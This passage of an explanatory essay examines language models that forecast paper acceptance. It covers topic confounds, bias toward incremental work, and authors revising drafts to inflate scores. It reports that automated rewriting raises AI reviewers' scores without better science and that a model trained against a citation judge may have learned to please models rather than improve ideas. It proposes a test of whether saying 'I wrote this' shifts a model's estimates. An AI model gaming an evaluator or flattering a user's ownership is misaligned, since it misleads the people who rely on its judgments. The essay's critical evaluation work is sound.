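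Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for journal tiers, because journals differ in subject matter as well as selectivity. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would have done better if superficial clues were enough, but a model might need training to learn which topics go with which tier. Their management models averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, where guessing would score 25%, so much of what the models had learned was specific to management.

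A paper's topic is legitimate evidence for a forecast, since an unfashionable subject can lower its chances, but it is misleading as a judgment of quality. An author told that a paper has a 15% chance can't tell whether to improve the argument or find a journal where the subject is more popular.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit the preference for incremental research that earlier studies have found among reviewers. A model that gives an original paper a low chance of success may be predicting that preference correctly. But the forecast does harm if an author abandons the paper because of it, or if a journal uses it to decide what to reject.

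### When authors write for the forecaster

Authors who can see a forecast can revise their work until the forecast rises. Some revisions will improve the work, but others will only add features that the model has learned to associate with success. Automated rewriting already raises AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. As more authors add these features, they become common in weak papers too, and the forecasts become too high.

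Authors can inflate a score without learning what the model scores highly. Scores from Georgantas's one-paragraph prompt varied so much between runs that someone who scored ten equally good drafts once each and kept the highest-scoring one would gain about 4 points on average by luck.

Tong and colleagues automated this kind of optimization by using a trained citation judge to reward another model for proposing research ideas. In 81.5% of comparisons, three other language models preferred the ideas it proposed after this training to the ones it proposed before. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the study can't show whether the model learned to propose better research or just research that language models like.

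The outcome depends on whether gatekeepers use the same forecaster. If they don't, new decisions will show that the forecasts were inflated, and developers can retrain the model. If they do, a high forecast makes a paper more likely to be accepted. The model will then look well calibrated even if the accepted papers are getting worse, and retraining it on those decisions will reinforce its biases. This may already be happening to some extent at conferences where reviewers rely heavily on language models.

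### What a sound test would look like

A convincing test would start with a random sample of everything submitted to a venue after the model's training cutoff, including work later withdrawn. The researchers would freeze the model, turn off search and publicly record a probability for each submission before any decisions. They would also fix any recalibration formula in advance and hide the forecasts from authors and gatekeepers to avoid influencing the results.

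The model would assess each submission in three separate conversations. The user wouldn't mention the author in the first, would say "I wrote this" in the second, and would say "another person wrote this" in the third. The test would show how much the wording changes the model's stated chance of acceptance, and which wording produces estimates closest to the real acceptance rate.

Researchers should compare the results with the venue's past acceptance rate and with forecasts from people who read the same manuscripts but not the reviews. They should report AUROC as well as the Brier score and calibration error. At ICLR's acceptance rate, a test would need roughly 600 submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement in Brier score over the base rate. Most tests of trained models on human experts' tasks have been far smaller.

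Existing studies each meet some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Closest study | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| New submissions, including rejected ones | Georgantas, ICLR 2026 | Forecasts recorded before the decisions |
| Recalibrated chances compared with a constant forecast | Macharla Vasu and colleagues, ICLR 2026 | A sample with the real acceptance rate |
| Forecasts made before the outcome | *FutureWorld* (2026) | Creative or professional work |
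| Comparison with human experts | Gong and colleagues | Rejected papers |
| Ownership framing varied | Sharma and colleagues' feedback experiments | Scores and real outcomes |

*FutureWorld* trains models on questions about events that haven't happened yet and rewards them by Brier score once the answers are known. A conference could collect forecasts of its own decisions in the same way. ICLR is well placed to do this because it already publishes rejected papers, and the 2021 NeurIPS survey shows that authors will estimate their own chances when asked.
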